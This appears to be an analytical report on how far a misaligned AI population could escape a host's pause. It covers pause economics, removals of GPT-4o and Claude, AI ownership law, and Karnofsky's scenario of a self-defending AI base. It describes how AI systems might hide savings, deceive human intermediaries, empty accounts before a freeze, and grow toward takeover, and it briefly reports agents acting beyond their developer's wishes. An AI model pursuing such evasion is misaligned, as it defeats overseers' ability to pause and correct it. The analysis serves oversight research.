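The threshold has risen a hundredfold, although the danger and the total cost are the same, because 99 percent of the benefit of each host's pause goes to others. At a probability of 5 percent, a single host would pause everything, but none of the hundred separate hosts would pause. With five equal hosts the threshold would be 1 percent, so the concentration of AI computing in a few companies makes a pause more likely. A regulator that could order all the hosts to pause together would also make a pause more likely,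 because it could count everyone's losses and bring the threshold back to 0.2 percent.

The arithmetic holds only if stopping a hundredth of the instances prevents a hundredth of the harm. If the other 99 percent could cause all the harm by themselves, a host that paused alone would prevent none of it and would have no selfish reason to pause, however likely the harm was.

Dependence on AI raises C, the cost of a pause. If economies relied on AI so heavily that a full pause cost 50 billion dollars, the single host's threshold would rise to 10 percent. Each of the hundred hosts would have to pay 500 million dollars to save itself 50 million, so it would refuse to pause even if it were certain of the harm. A short pause can lower C. If a one-hour stop cost 10 million dollars and was long enough to find out whether the worry was justified, a single host should order it even if the probability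 of harm were only 0.002 percent.

All of this requires a reasonable estimate of p, which is hard to get. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's risk report in October 2026. It agreed that catastrophic risk from misaligned Anthropic models was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, but it was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

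### Removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT

No company has yet had to pause a large AI population because it was working against people. Past withdrawals of popular models for other reasons give some idea of C, but none of p or L.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it introduced GPT-5. Some users had become attached to the older model, and after strong protests the company brought it back for paying subscribers (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). The subscribers had asked for more time to move their work, and many preferred GPT-4o's warmth, according to OpenAI (2026).

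OpenAI tried again on 29 January 2026, giving users about two weeks' notice, and withdrew the model on 13 February. By then only 0.1 percent of users chose it on a given day. OpenAI had also used the complaints to change the personality of later models. In Emerson's terms, the company had given users another source of what they wanted, so they lost most of their power to keep the old model.

The protests kept GPT-4o available for about six more months, without the model having to do anything. This is some evidence that users' attachment can delay a withdrawal, but OpenAI was only simplifying its product and had no strong reason to insist. If it had believed that GPT-4o was dangerous, a few angry subscribers might have had much less influence.

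Even the final retirement, which removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users, did not stop every instance of it. Business customers could use the model in their custom chatbots until 3 April, and OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says it would stay available through the API, which lets other companies build it into their software.

### Removing Claude from federal agencies

The American government's attempt to remove Claude from its agencies in 2026 is a better test, since the president gave the order and the customer was large. The dispute began in a contract negotiation, when the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose and Anthropic refused to permit mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such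 as the Pentagon six months to phase it out.

Some agencies complied within hours. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude the same day, and the General Services Administration announced that it was suspending Anthropic's models on a service it runs for other agencies. The Treasury had removed the models by the end of the following week. About a month after the order, according to FedScoop, Anthropic knew of six agencies that had ended contracts or stopped using its technology, while ten more had contracts or used it through third parties.

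The Pentagon took far longer. A memorandum of 5 March gave its departments 180 days, until 1 September, to phase out Claude. During that period, staff told Reuters, in a report carried by Air Force Times, that some colleagues were deliberately slow to replace it. Others were using Excel to do by hand the work Claude had done. One federal technology chief planned to delay in the hope that the two sides would settle. Joe Saunders, who runs a security company that works for the government, said that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

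On 10 September the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters that about 90 percent of the work had moved (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). By 5 October the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). That was just over seven months after the president's order and about five weeks after the deadline, but much sooner than Saunders's estimate suggested.

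Courts complicated the removal. The injunction of 26 March suspended the order after 27 days, although it left the Pentagon free to change suppliers. On 27 August the same court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The government had also labelled the company a supply chain risk under a second law. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that label by two votes to one, which let the Pentagon continue the removal, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. A month later, 17 former officials asked the appeals court to reconsider, according to Vincent.

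The difference between a few hours and seven months came mostly from how each agency used Claude. An agency whose staff opened Claude in a browser could block the site. The Pentagon had built Claude into Maven, a system that analyses intelligence and helps select targets, so Maven's contractor had to rebuild parts of the software around another model. The Pentagon could have acted faster, but it chose a gradual phase-out because it did not want to lose the work in the meantime. If its leaders had thought that Claude was about to do something catastrophic, they could have shut it off first and dealt with the consequences afterwards.

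The government also had trouble giving up Anthropic's best models. In April, while the injunction was in force, news reports cited by the court said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was deploying Anthropic's new model Mythos. Michael claimed that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better". He had an obvious interest in calling the change a success, and staff who had built their working habits around Claude had an interest in calling it a disaster.

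Michael thought the Pentagon's real mistake had been to rely on one model, and the Pentagon now uses several. That makes any single model easier to remove, which is useful if the fault lies in one company's weights. It helps much less with pausing every model at once, because the Pentagon removed Claude by giving its work to other AI systems, which would also be paused.

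## Checking what AI systems can own and sign, directly or through people

If an AI population had savings in a bank account its host didn't know about, the host could pause the instances it runs and copies elsewhere could still spend the money on more servers. Whether a population could build up such savings depends on what the law lets an AI system own and sign, and on what people are willing to own and sign for it.

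### No AI system is a legal person

As of early December 2026, no country appears to recognise any AI system as a legal person. When an AI system makes a promise, courts look for the human or company behind it. *Principals* (D’Souza, 2026) describes a Canadian case. In November 2022, a man whose grandmother had died asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him to book at full price and claim the discount later, which the airline did not allow. He took Air Canada to a tribunal, where the airline argued that it was not responsible for what the chatbot had told him. The tribunal member replied that this would make the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and ordered the airline to pay.

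American contract law is similar. Under the federal Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act of 2000, a contract can be valid even if software agreed to it without human review, provided that the software's action is legally attributable to the person it binds. An AI agent can therefore agree to a supply contract for its user, but the user is the party to it, so only the user can sue if the supplier never delivers.

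Some American states have ruled out AI personhood by statute. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, and Tennessee has since joined them. Legislators in twelve states have introduced bills of this kind. Oklahoma's House of Representatives approved one by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, which found no expiry date in any of the bills. AI was a minor concern in several states. Washington, South Carolina and Missouri copied Utah's list of eleven things that cannot be persons, which includes AI alongside the weather and astronomical objects. The Washington bill followed a local vote to give legal rights to a river.

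AI systems had no legal personality before these laws, so for now the laws don't change their status. But they stop a state's judges from recognising AI legal personality later unless the legislature changes the law. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which campaigns for legal rights for animals, has challenged Utah's law on the ground that it interferes with the courts' role.

### What Ohio's bill would forbid

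Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in September 2025 and not yet law, is unusually specific about property. Strohacker (2025), in *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, sets out its contents for the state's legislators. The bill would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from:

- being a person or having any form of legal personhood
- marrying a human or another AI system
- serving as an officer, director or manager of a company or other legal entity
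- owning, controlling or holding title to any form of property.

Appointing an AI system as a director would have no legal effect, and an AI system could not bear liability. The user or owner would be liable for any harm it caused, and the developer might have to pay if a design defect caused it. A parent company would be liable only in certain cases, for example if someone had deliberately left a subsidiary with too little money to pay damages.

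The bill's property clause matters most for judging an AI population's wealth. It would attribute any asset associated with an AI system to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating the system. If a fund used an AI system to decide which shares to buy, the bill would bar the system from being the "controller" of the shares, but its remedy would be to treat them as the fund's, which they already were. The fund could go on following the system's decisions, so the bill would settle who owns the shares but have much less effect on who or what chooses them.

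### Leaving a company in software's hands

The law professor Shawn Bayern argued in 2014 that American company law already had a gap through which software could control property. He had in mind the limited liability company, or LLC, whose owners are called members. An LLC's members write their own operating agreement, and the law leaves them very free in what they put in it. Bayern's route has four steps:

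1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The person adopts an operating agreement that commits the company to do whatever a particular piece of software decides.
3. The person transfers the software and some money to the company.
4. The person resigns, leaving a company with no members and an operating agreement that is still in force.

The software now controls a legal person without becoming one. The last step is the weakest because many state laws dissolve an LLC that has had no members for some period, such as 90 days. The argument therefore depends on whether the operating agreement can override that rule. Judges have had little occasion to test this reading of the statutes.

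Another law professor, Lynn LoPucki, accepted the reading in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) and expected companies without human controllers to do best in crime and terrorism, where software has an advantage because nobody can imprison it. A company would also give software an identity, so that it could trade without revealing what it was. LoPucki doubted that any one government could prevent this. Companies can easily move to another state's law, states compete for the fees companies pay, and governments often do not know who controls the companies on their registers.

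An essay in the journal Science made a more cautious version of the claim in 2023. John Nay, who co-wrote it, now runs an AI company called Norm Ai. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) summarises the essay as arguing that nothing in several states' law clearly prevents an AI agent from running a company with no human in charge. That is a weaker claim than saying the law allows it. A bank that was unsure whether a memberless company still existed could refuse to open an account for it.

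An AI population trying to avoid notice would have little reason to attempt Bayern's fourth step. It could use an LLC with one human member who always takes the software's advice. That arrangement is ordinary, and nobody would have to defend a novel legal theory in court to use it.

### Delaware's proposed AI company

Delaware is the legal home of more than two million companies, whose taxes and fees bring in about a third of the state's revenue. In June 2026 a state committee proposed the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), a new legal form for businesses run by AI agents. Companies could try it only in a "sandbox", a supervised programme that can exempt participants from some state rules. The terms below come from the 2 June draft of the Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026).

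| Matter | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Management | An AI agent manages the company and conducts its business |
| Ownership | The company has exactly one member, which may not be another AIC |
| Capital | Assets must exceed debts by a minimum amount that the Secretary of State sets, and the company must have at least that amount in cash or something close to it |
| Records | The agent must document every action it takes in a signed record |
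| Purpose | Any lawful business except banking |
| Suspension | The Secretary of State may suspend a test immediately and order the company to close |
| Duration | 30 months for the programme, and at most 24 for each test |

The member is like a sole shareholder. It puts in the money, receives the profits and is not normally liable for the company's debts. The member loses that protection if it leaves the company short of capital, uses the company for fraud or a wilful breach of the law, or lets the company do business that the member should have known was outside the company's stated purpose.

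An AIC would be a legal person, but the agent that managed it would have little of an owner's security. The member could retrain the agent, close the company at any time and keep whatever was left after the debts were paid. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the bill's main drafter, told Spotlight Delaware that AI agents could carry out almost any business activity, including filing lawsuits. Under the draft, however, only the member may bring a claim in the company's name, even when the member has breached its own duties of loyalty and care to the company.

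An AIC also would not reliably outlive the person behind it, whereas an airline outlives its founders. A member that dies or goes bankrupt automatically stops being the member, and an AIC without a member has to wind up its business, so the draft rules out Bayern's ownerless company.

Officials would have a lot of control. The Secretary of State could suspend a test with reasonable grounds to believe that the participant was about to break the law or act contrary to public policy. The participant could appeal only to the programme's committee. Every applicant would have to swear that it was technically able to terminate its agent.

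The plan has been criticised mainly for protecting members from liability. Jenkins (2026), in *Delaware Contemplates an “Artificial Intelligence Company”*, asks why anyone would want to shield the owners of Skynet, the murderous computer system in the Terminator films, and reports another lawyer's doubt that the shield would work. On 26 October James Comer, chair of the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor to ask for documents about safety assessments and the role of industry. He warned that the inquiry could lead to federal legislation restricting what states do with AI, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). It is fair to ask about the role of industry, because Nay and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez wrote their defence of the plan together. Nay's company leads the partnership developing the plan, and Patibanda-Sanchez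 is the Secretary of State who would run the programme.

No AIC exists yet. The bill was still a draft when Quinn (2026) described it on 19 November in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, and its supporters expect to introduce it in 2027.

### Splitting one business into a hundred companies

Rules about a company's capital assume that creating and running another company takes some effort. Claudio Zucca, an economist at the European Investment Bank, argues that AI removes that effort. He treats personhood for AI as a grant of limited liability and asks who pays when something goes wrong (Legal Theory Blog, *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, 2026).

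Suppose a business has 1,000 AI agents and $10 million, and one agent makes a mistake that costs somebody $5 million.

- If all the agents work for one company, the victim can claim against the whole 10 million and recover everything.
- If the owner has divided them among 100 companies with ten agents and 100,000 dollars each, the victim can recover 100,000 dollars, or 2 percent of the loss.

The owner has put up the same amount of money in both cases. A law requiring every company to have 100,000 dollars would not help, because all 100 companies would comply. Human owners use this trick too, but somebody has to do the accounts and file the papers for each company, and AI agents could do that at almost no cost.

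Zucca's second point is that companies that look separate may all run on the same model. Insurance depends on losses being mostly independent, as house fires are. A flaw in one set of weights could make each of the 100 companies cause a 5-million-dollar loss on the same day, leaving 10 million dollars to cover 500 million dollars of harm. Ordinary solvency rules do little about this. For example, insurers may have to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst 0.5 percent of outcomes, which gives them almost no reason to prevent a rarer disaster. Zucca proposes adding up the liabilities of companies under common control. Developers would also have to pay for harm caused by defects in their models and hold capital to cover it.

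Delaware's draft tests capital one company at a time, which Zucca warns against. The committee could refuse to admit a hundredth near-identical company, so splitting into many companies would be hard during the trial. But Patibanda-Sanchez hopes to move the AIC into ordinary state law if the trial goes well, and a committee can't examine every application if thousands arrive.

### What Manfred needed a human for

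In May 2026 an AI agent called Manfred became briefly famous for setting up its own company. da Costa (2026), in *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet*, quotes a post from Manfred's X account: "I do not need permission to exist." CoinDesk's *AI agent forms its own company, gets ready to trade crypto* reported that Manfred had obtained a tax number, a federally insured bank account and a cryptocurrency wallet. Manfred runs on ClawBank, a project of developer Justice Conder, who believes that no agent had done this before.

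BlockEden.xyz's *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026) reports that the agent applied for the company's tax number by completing Form SS-4 on the tax authority's website, and received it within seconds. The agent then opened the bank account in the company's name, supplying the customer-identification information that American banking law requires.

Accounts of the human part conflict. Claw Times reports that no human told the agent what to do next at any step, while the blog Rentier Digital writes that "Conder filled a form". The official requirements are a better guide than either, because they apply whoever does the typing:

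- Form SS-4 has to name a "responsible party" who controls the company. Unless the applicant is a government body, this has to be a human with a taxpayer number, and the form carries a declaration under penalty of perjury.
- A bank that opens an account for a company normally has to identify at least one human who controls it.
- State company law expects a legal person to sign the document that creates an LLC.

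At least one human, most likely Conder, should therefore be listed by name and number as the responsible party for Manfred's company. Software may have filled in the whole form, but it could not have listed itself in that role. Manfred also could not own the company, because a company's owners have to be legal persons.

Two months earlier, according to Rentier Digital, Coinbase's chief executive Brian Armstrong had pointed out that AI agents cannot open bank accounts because they fail the identity checks. Manfred's account is consistent with this, because the customer was a company, and companies pass the checks by presenting a person.

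The episode does show that the paperwork has become very quick. Meow's *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company* advertises a service in which a user asks Claude or ChatGPT to form a company and open its bank account. A person can now do in one conversation what once took days. The tax authority limits the damage slightly by issuing only one tax number per responsible party per day, so one willing person could serve as the responsible party for at most 365 new companies a year.

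### Wallets, payment accounts and a shop in San Francisco

Manfred comes much closer to owning its cryptocurrency wallet than the bank account. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that a single private key, which is a secret number, controls the basic kind of account on Ethereum, a large cryptocurrency network. Anyone who knows the key can send the money, and the network does not check whether the sender is a human, a company or a program. Claw Times describes Manfred's wallet as "self-custodial", which means that no bank or exchange keeps the key.

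The wallet's key still has to be stored on a computer. If it is in a file on a rented server, whoever runs the server may be able to read it and take the money. Some chips have sealed areas that are supposed to keep their contents secret even from the machine's owner, and Xia and colleagues describe a proposed standard that would accept keys generated there. The host could still switch the machine off. That wouldn't give the host the money, but it would cut off the agent's access unless the agent had stored a copy of the key elsewhere.

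Most businesses do not want their agents to have this much freedom. Newer Ethereum accounts can limit what an agent spends or end its permission after a set time. *Tether backs Mural to build guardrails for AI payments* (Brooks, 2026) reports a 15-million-dollar investment in Mural, a company that combines such controls with identity checks. Its system connects bank accounts to stablecoins, cryptocurrency tokens meant to keep the value of an ordinary currency. The human or company that passes the checks owns the money, and the agent can spend it within limits, like an employee with a company credit card.

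AI agents can also hire people. At Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco that opened in April 2026, an agent called Luna chooses the stock, sets the prices and hires the staff. Quinn describes the shop as an experiment in how much of a retail business AI can manage. Luna cannot legally be a tenant or an employer, so the lease and the employment contracts have to be in the name of a person or a company. Shop assistants with unpaid wages would have to sue that person or company, even if they took all their instructions from Luna.

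### Who can freeze each holding

These substitutes for ownership differ widely in who can take them away and how fast. The times in the table assume that someone already knows about the holding and connects it with the AI system.

| Holding | Legal owner | Who can freeze it or take it away | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank account of a company like Manfred's | The company | The bank, by its own decision or on official orders | Minutes at the bank, but days or weeks for a court order |
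| Agent's payment account | The customer who passed the identity checks | The customer or the payment company | Seconds to minutes |
| Stablecoins in a self-custodial wallet | Probably whoever runs the agent | The issuer, for most large stablecoins, or anyone with the key | Hours or days for the issuer, seconds with the key |
| Bitcoin or ether in a self-custodial wallet | Probably whoever runs the agent | Anyone with the key | Seconds with the key, perhaps never without it |
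| A shop like Andon Market | The business behind the experiment | That business, which can replace the agent, or the landlord through a court | Seconds to replace the agent, weeks or months to evict the business |
| An AIC's assets, if Delaware passes its bill | The AIC | The member, the Secretary of State or a court | An order at once, then as long as the bank takes |

Only a wallet holding bitcoin or ether is beyond the reach of banks, issuers and officials, but it is awkward to use for large purchases. A cloud company that accepts cryptocurrency may still want to know who the customer is, and a land registry will not record a private key as the owner of land. An AI system would need a legal person to buy a data centre with the money.

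A bank may freeze an account too late to stop the money from leaving. According to Rentier Digital, ClawBank's accounts can use FedNow, a payment system that settles transfers within seconds, so an agent that expected a freeze could empty its account while the bank's staff were still discussing it. A paused agent can't send anything, so a host that suspects its agents of hiding money should pause them before it calls the bank.

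### Why a ban does not stop people from holding things for AI

A law like Ohio's bill would stop an AI system from owning things openly. No registry would list it as a landowner, no company could make it a director, and anyone who dealt with it would know that a court would disregard its claims. But the system could still ask a human to be the owner. The human could open the account, sign the lease and buy the servers, then use them as the system suggests. Each of these acts is lawful for a human, and Ohio's rule that assets belong to the responsible person would confirm that the human owned them.

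To stop this, the law would have to forbid people from following an AI system's advice about their own property. No legislature could enforce that while millions of people ask chatbots what to do with their savings. A state's ban also has limited reach, since Ohio, for example, does not decide who may manage a company in the Cayman Islands. Meow already advertises accounts for companies from the Cayman Islands, Panama and Singapore.

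An intermediary is still a poor substitute for ownership. If an AI system pays a man a million dollars to buy servers, he can keep them for himself. The system cannot sue him, and it cannot report him without revealing itself. To reduce the risk, it can pay in instalments, promise him more work or have a second intermediary watch him. Drug smugglers use these methods with their partners, as well as violence, but they still lose a lot of money to theft.

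The difficulty grows with the number of people involved. Suppose that every intermediary knows the truth and has a 1 percent chance of revealing it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that nobody does so within the year is:

- 99 percent with one intermediary
- 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, with 100
- 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1 percent, with 500.

An AI system could improve these odds by deceiving its intermediaries. A lawyer who thinks the client is a businesswoman in Singapore cannot reveal that it is an AI system. Banks and large cloud companies ask harder questions than lawyers do about who the real customer is, so deception would work best for small purchases. Keeping a few hundred thousand dollars in a few hidden accounts seems quite feasible today. Hiding the owner of a billion-dollar data centre would be harder, since its lenders, builders and power company would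 all want to know who they were dealing with.

An AI system doesn't need to hide if it acts through a large company with the same aims. A firm that lets its AI agents decide how to invest its profits gives them far more money to direct than Manfred's company is likely to have. The chair of Delaware's committee said in June that Morgan Stanley was already giving AI agents access to stock-trading platforms. The bank can withdraw that access, but a ban on AI ownership would not affect the arrangement, because the agents own none of the shares.

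### Legal standing gives creditors someone to sue

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that legal standing would make an AI system easier to control, because a legal identity creates a "defined target" for responsibility and damages. Delaware's draft would make that target easy to find by requiring every AIC to have a registered agent, a business that accepts legal papers on its behalf, with a real office in Delaware and a human there during working hours. The AIC would also have cash to pay claims and a signed record of everything its manager had done. A court would presume that the manager intended the foreseeable results of its actions, so a victim would not have to prove what happened inside a neural network.

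Someone who has lost money to an unregistered agent with a cryptocurrency wallet can see the wallet's address and perhaps the stolen money in it, but has no name to put on a lawsuit. If the agent runs on servers rented under a false name, it could take months to find out who rented them.

LoPucki's fear that companies would help software to hide is compatible with Delaware's argument because the two concern different kinds of company. An AIC must have "AIC", or the words it stands for, in its name and must tell its business partners what it is before dealing with them. An ordinary LLC does not have to disclose that its only member does whatever an AI system recommends. A population with something to hide would choose the LLC, and Delaware's draft would not prevent this because joining the programme is voluntary.

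For businesses that did register, the draft would give the authorities a means of control besides a pause. An AIC's agent might run on servers abroad, where no American official could order the host to stop it. Officials could still close the company and have a court freeze its account in Delaware, and the agent would then have to find another way to pay for its servers.

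## Judging what access inside institutions can replace

Hidden accounts and willing intermediaries might give an AI population a few hundred thousand dollars to spend. A bank or government department that relies on AI agents gives them far more to work with, and does so openly because it wants the work done. The best argument that access makes up for ownership therefore concerns AI systems that institutions trust.

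### Karnofsky's argument for a secure base

Karnofsky set out that case in the appendix to his essay on Cold Takes. He asks the reader to suppose that AI systems with roughly human abilities want to overpower humanity and will cooperate to do it. They then need what he calls an "AI headquarters", a secure base where they could run servers and make plans without anyone pausing them. His argument has four steps:

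1. Humans spread AI systems through the economy because it is profitable.
2. Some of these systems win human allies, or use a company's resources for their own purposes.
3. Some of the property they use becomes safe from shutdown.
4. The base grows until it can defend itself, and eventually attack.

Humans do most of the work of spreading AI, so the systems mainly have to wait. Karnofsky compares them to a population before a civil war, in which most people don't attack until they have a real chance of winning. He expects people to catch individual systems misbehaving occasionally, but not to give up AI as a result.

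A person might help AI systems for money, under threat, or in the hope of good treatment if AI ends up in charge, and could then rent servers and buy premises for them. Alternatively, the systems might stay on a company's hardware and work for themselves while the company believes they are working for it.

A base in an ally's name looks like an ordinary business. The ally's property rights also protect it, since the police normally need grounds for suspicion to search a building. A base on a company's own servers has no such protection and lasts only until the company discovers it. Karnofsky adds that AI systems already operating military equipment might defend a site by force or make a deal with a government.

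A base that earns money can buy more hardware and pay more allies. Karnofsky thinks it could eventually have enough weapons and allies that humans would hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today. AI systems in ordinary use elsewhere could then join it, leaving humans with little help from their own machines.

Karnofsky thinks restricting AI to a small share of the world's computers would not remove the danger. Plenty of hardware would still be for rent, and a system that escaped with a few copies of itself could fill that hardware with more copies, facing little competition. His argument therefore doesn't strictly require AI to spread through the economy first, although doing so makes the later steps easier.

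The base would be most vulnerable after it became too big to hide and before it could defend itself. A small country deters attack because everybody knows how much an attacker would lose. A base can't do this while it is secret, and if the authorities discover it early, the police can walk in. Karnofsky replies that the authorities might still hesitate, because they wouldn't know how dangerous the AI systems seeking independence were. He calls the appendix speculative and does not estimate how likely any of its scenarios is.

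### Acting without a body

Amodei points out that people already do a great deal for others they have never met, which supports Karnofsky's argument. A warehouse worker packs whatever order appears on the screen, and a clerk releases a payment once the right approvals are in the system. Both follow instructions because they came through their employer's usual channels, without checking whether a human wrote them. An AI system with permission to use those channels can therefore move goods and money without a robot.

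But the worker acts for the employer. If the employer announces that the AI system no longer has permission to place orders, the worker stops packing them.

Amodei thinks a country of geniuses would have a "fairly good shot" at taking over the world if it chose to, and he treats whether it would choose to as the key question. Its chances would also depend on how much access its hosts had given it and how easily they could revoke that access.

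### How far AI has moved into companies and governments

AI companies have gone furthest in using AI for their own work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its software, up from a few percent before February 2025. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April that AI generated 75 percent of the company's new code, up from 50 percent the previous autumn, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Google's engineers still have to approve the code.

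These percentages are easy to misread. When Amodei said that AI was writing 90 percent of the code on many Anthropic teams, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* put the company-wide average nearer 50 percent. The share of code AI writes is also weak evidence of who decided what to build. In May, Anthropic's engineers still set the goals and reviewed the results, while Claude worked out the method.

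Claude's access at Anthropic can still be extensive. When a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster used to train AI systems, with very little guidance. Claude found the single setting responsible in about two hours.

Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) that almost everyone at OpenAI uses Codex, the company's agent for coding and other work. The total number of active Codex users rose more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. More than 10 percent of users manage at least three agents at once at some point each week.

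The American military has also adopted AI quickly. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, reports that 1.7 million of the Pentagon's 3 million personnel had used its AI platform by September, and that about half a million used it nearly every day. When President Trump's second term began, only about 80,000 people at the Pentagon were using generative AI. Staff have built 100,000 agents on the platform, and the Pentagon plans to put leading models on its secret and top-secret networks. Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, gives a higher figure from another official.

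Finance has better data on what agents may do. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulate British finance, published a survey in October. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the results for the 105 firms that completed all of it, 80 percent of which had deployed agents:

| What the firms use agents for | Share reporting it |
|---|---|
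| Supporting human decisions | 80% |
| Carrying out actions within preset rules | 46% |
| Acting with some independence, but with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Starting and carrying out actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% |
| Sensitive tasks such as making trades or payments, now or within a year | At most 9% |

JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report. These firms have given AI systems plenty of access but little authority. The survey is small and relies on the firms' own accounts, so actual practice may differ somewhat.

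The limits may loosen as institutions pursue wider use of AI. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026) calls scaling AI across the industry a "strategic imperative". The law firm Burges Salmon quotes a speech by Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, who expects agents to transact for consumers and to devise and execute trades. Staff shortages can also loosen the limits. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that view from an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture.

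### Which steps have evidence behind them

The figures strongly support Karnofsky's claim that humans would spread AI because doing so is profitable. He made this claim before ChatGPT existed, and companies and governments have since done much as he expected.

There is also good evidence that AI systems can direct people and use company resources when the host approves. For example, Claude has worked on the training cluster, and Andon Market's AI manager hires human shop assistants. There is much less evidence that AI systems would do these things against a host's wishes. DiMolfetta (2026), in *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*, reports a disclosure that suggests agents can go further than their developer would like, but it is not evidence that they wanted a base of their own.

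Karnofsky assumes that some property would become safe from shutdown, and no publicly known AI population has such property. Growth is a more ordinary assumption, since businesses routinely reinvest their profits, but it depends on having a safe place to grow. He also assumes from the start that the systems share an aim and cooperate. That is reasonable in an essay about whether AI could defeat humanity, but anyone estimating how likely such a defeat is would need evidence for the assumption.

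### What access can replace, function by function

Suppose an AI population does want something its hosts would reject. The table compares AI access with the substitutes that small states and exiled governments rely on, using the same questions for each.

| Function | What access offers instead | Who can take it away | How fast | Up to what scale | Must it stay hidden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
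| Information | Files that agents read for their work | The host | Seconds to minutes | Whatever the host lets them read | Only its use against the host |
| Influence | Advice that people follow | Anyone who stops following it | At the next decision | A whole institution | Only the aim behind it |
| Spending | A budget | The host or a payment company | Seconds to minutes | The budget | Only purchases outside the task |
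| Labour | The agents' own work, and staff who follow their instructions | The host | Minutes | Every task the host assigns | Only work outside the task |
| Savings | Money or hardware in someone else's name | The legal owner | At an audit, or whenever the owner likes | Small | Yes |
| Defence | The host's reluctance to lose the work | The host, by accepting the loss | Minutes to months | As far as the host depends on the agents | No |
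| Open bargaining | Users or staff who speak up for a system | The host, by ignoring them | At once | Requests the host can afford to grant | Any aims the host would reject |
| Long-term plans | Stored notes, and aims that copies share | The host, by deleting notes or retraining | Hours to weeks | Perhaps one or two generations of models | Yes |

An AI population probably compares best with a country in its access to information. An agent with access to a ministry's files reads, as part of its normal work, the kind of information that governments spend heavily on spies to get. Pausing the agent does not retrieve anything it has already sent elsewhere.

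An agent can have influence without authority over anything. If it reads 200 loan applications and recommends ten, it has effectively rejected most of the others before a human looks. Humans can resist this influence by checking the work, but that takes time. In a study of 718 firms, *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found that after firms adopt coding agents, reviews take longer and a larger share of code changes need revision. People at these firms still check the work, but longer reviews give managers a reason to check less.

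An agent with a large budget can hire contractors and buy equipment, but the host owns everything the agent buys and has the invoices. If the agent buys a million dollars' worth of servers, it can decide how to use them only until somebody gives its job to another agent.

Access is a poor substitute for savings. A country can add to its reserves after a good year, but when an AI population earns an extra million dollars, the money goes to its host. The population also cannot store computing time, since an hour that a chip spends idle is lost. To save anything, it would have to turn its work into money or hardware, which somebody else would own.

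The host's dependence on the agents gives them some defence, because pausing them can cause it a serious loss. That defence fails once the host decides to accept the loss, as when the Pentagon removed Claude despite relying heavily on it. An army, by contrast, can still protect a country after an enemy has decided to attack.

Control of weapons would be different. A host can normally end an AI system's access to a drone, but perhaps not if the system can use the drone to stop anyone who tries. An AI population that controlled weapons this way might be able to defend its own data centre. A security adviser should therefore worry more about letting AI systems operate weapons without giving humans a separate way to disable them than about millions of people using AI to write memos.

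To bargain openly, an AI population would first have to tell its host that it had aims of its own, which would give the host a reason to investigate and retrain it. Even if the host agreed to a deal, no court would enforce it for an AI system. A country, by contrast, can publish its demands and sign a treaty, and other governments will notice if someone breaks it.

Long-term plans are difficult because hosts often replace models. During the Navier–Stokes project, which lasted only days, OpenAI switched its agents to a further-trained version of the model. A five-year plan would have to survive several such changes, and any notes used to continue it would be on machines the host could search. A population might manage without notes if every new model developed the same aims in training, but it could not count on that.

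Access can give an AI population a lot of power over what an institution does in the short term, but much less ability to keep that power when the institution objects.

### Checking AI systems with other AI systems

Hosts can use AI to monitor other AI. At Anthropic, Claude automatically reviews every proposed change to the company's code before anyone can add it. Based on a test on past changes, the company estimated that these reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website.

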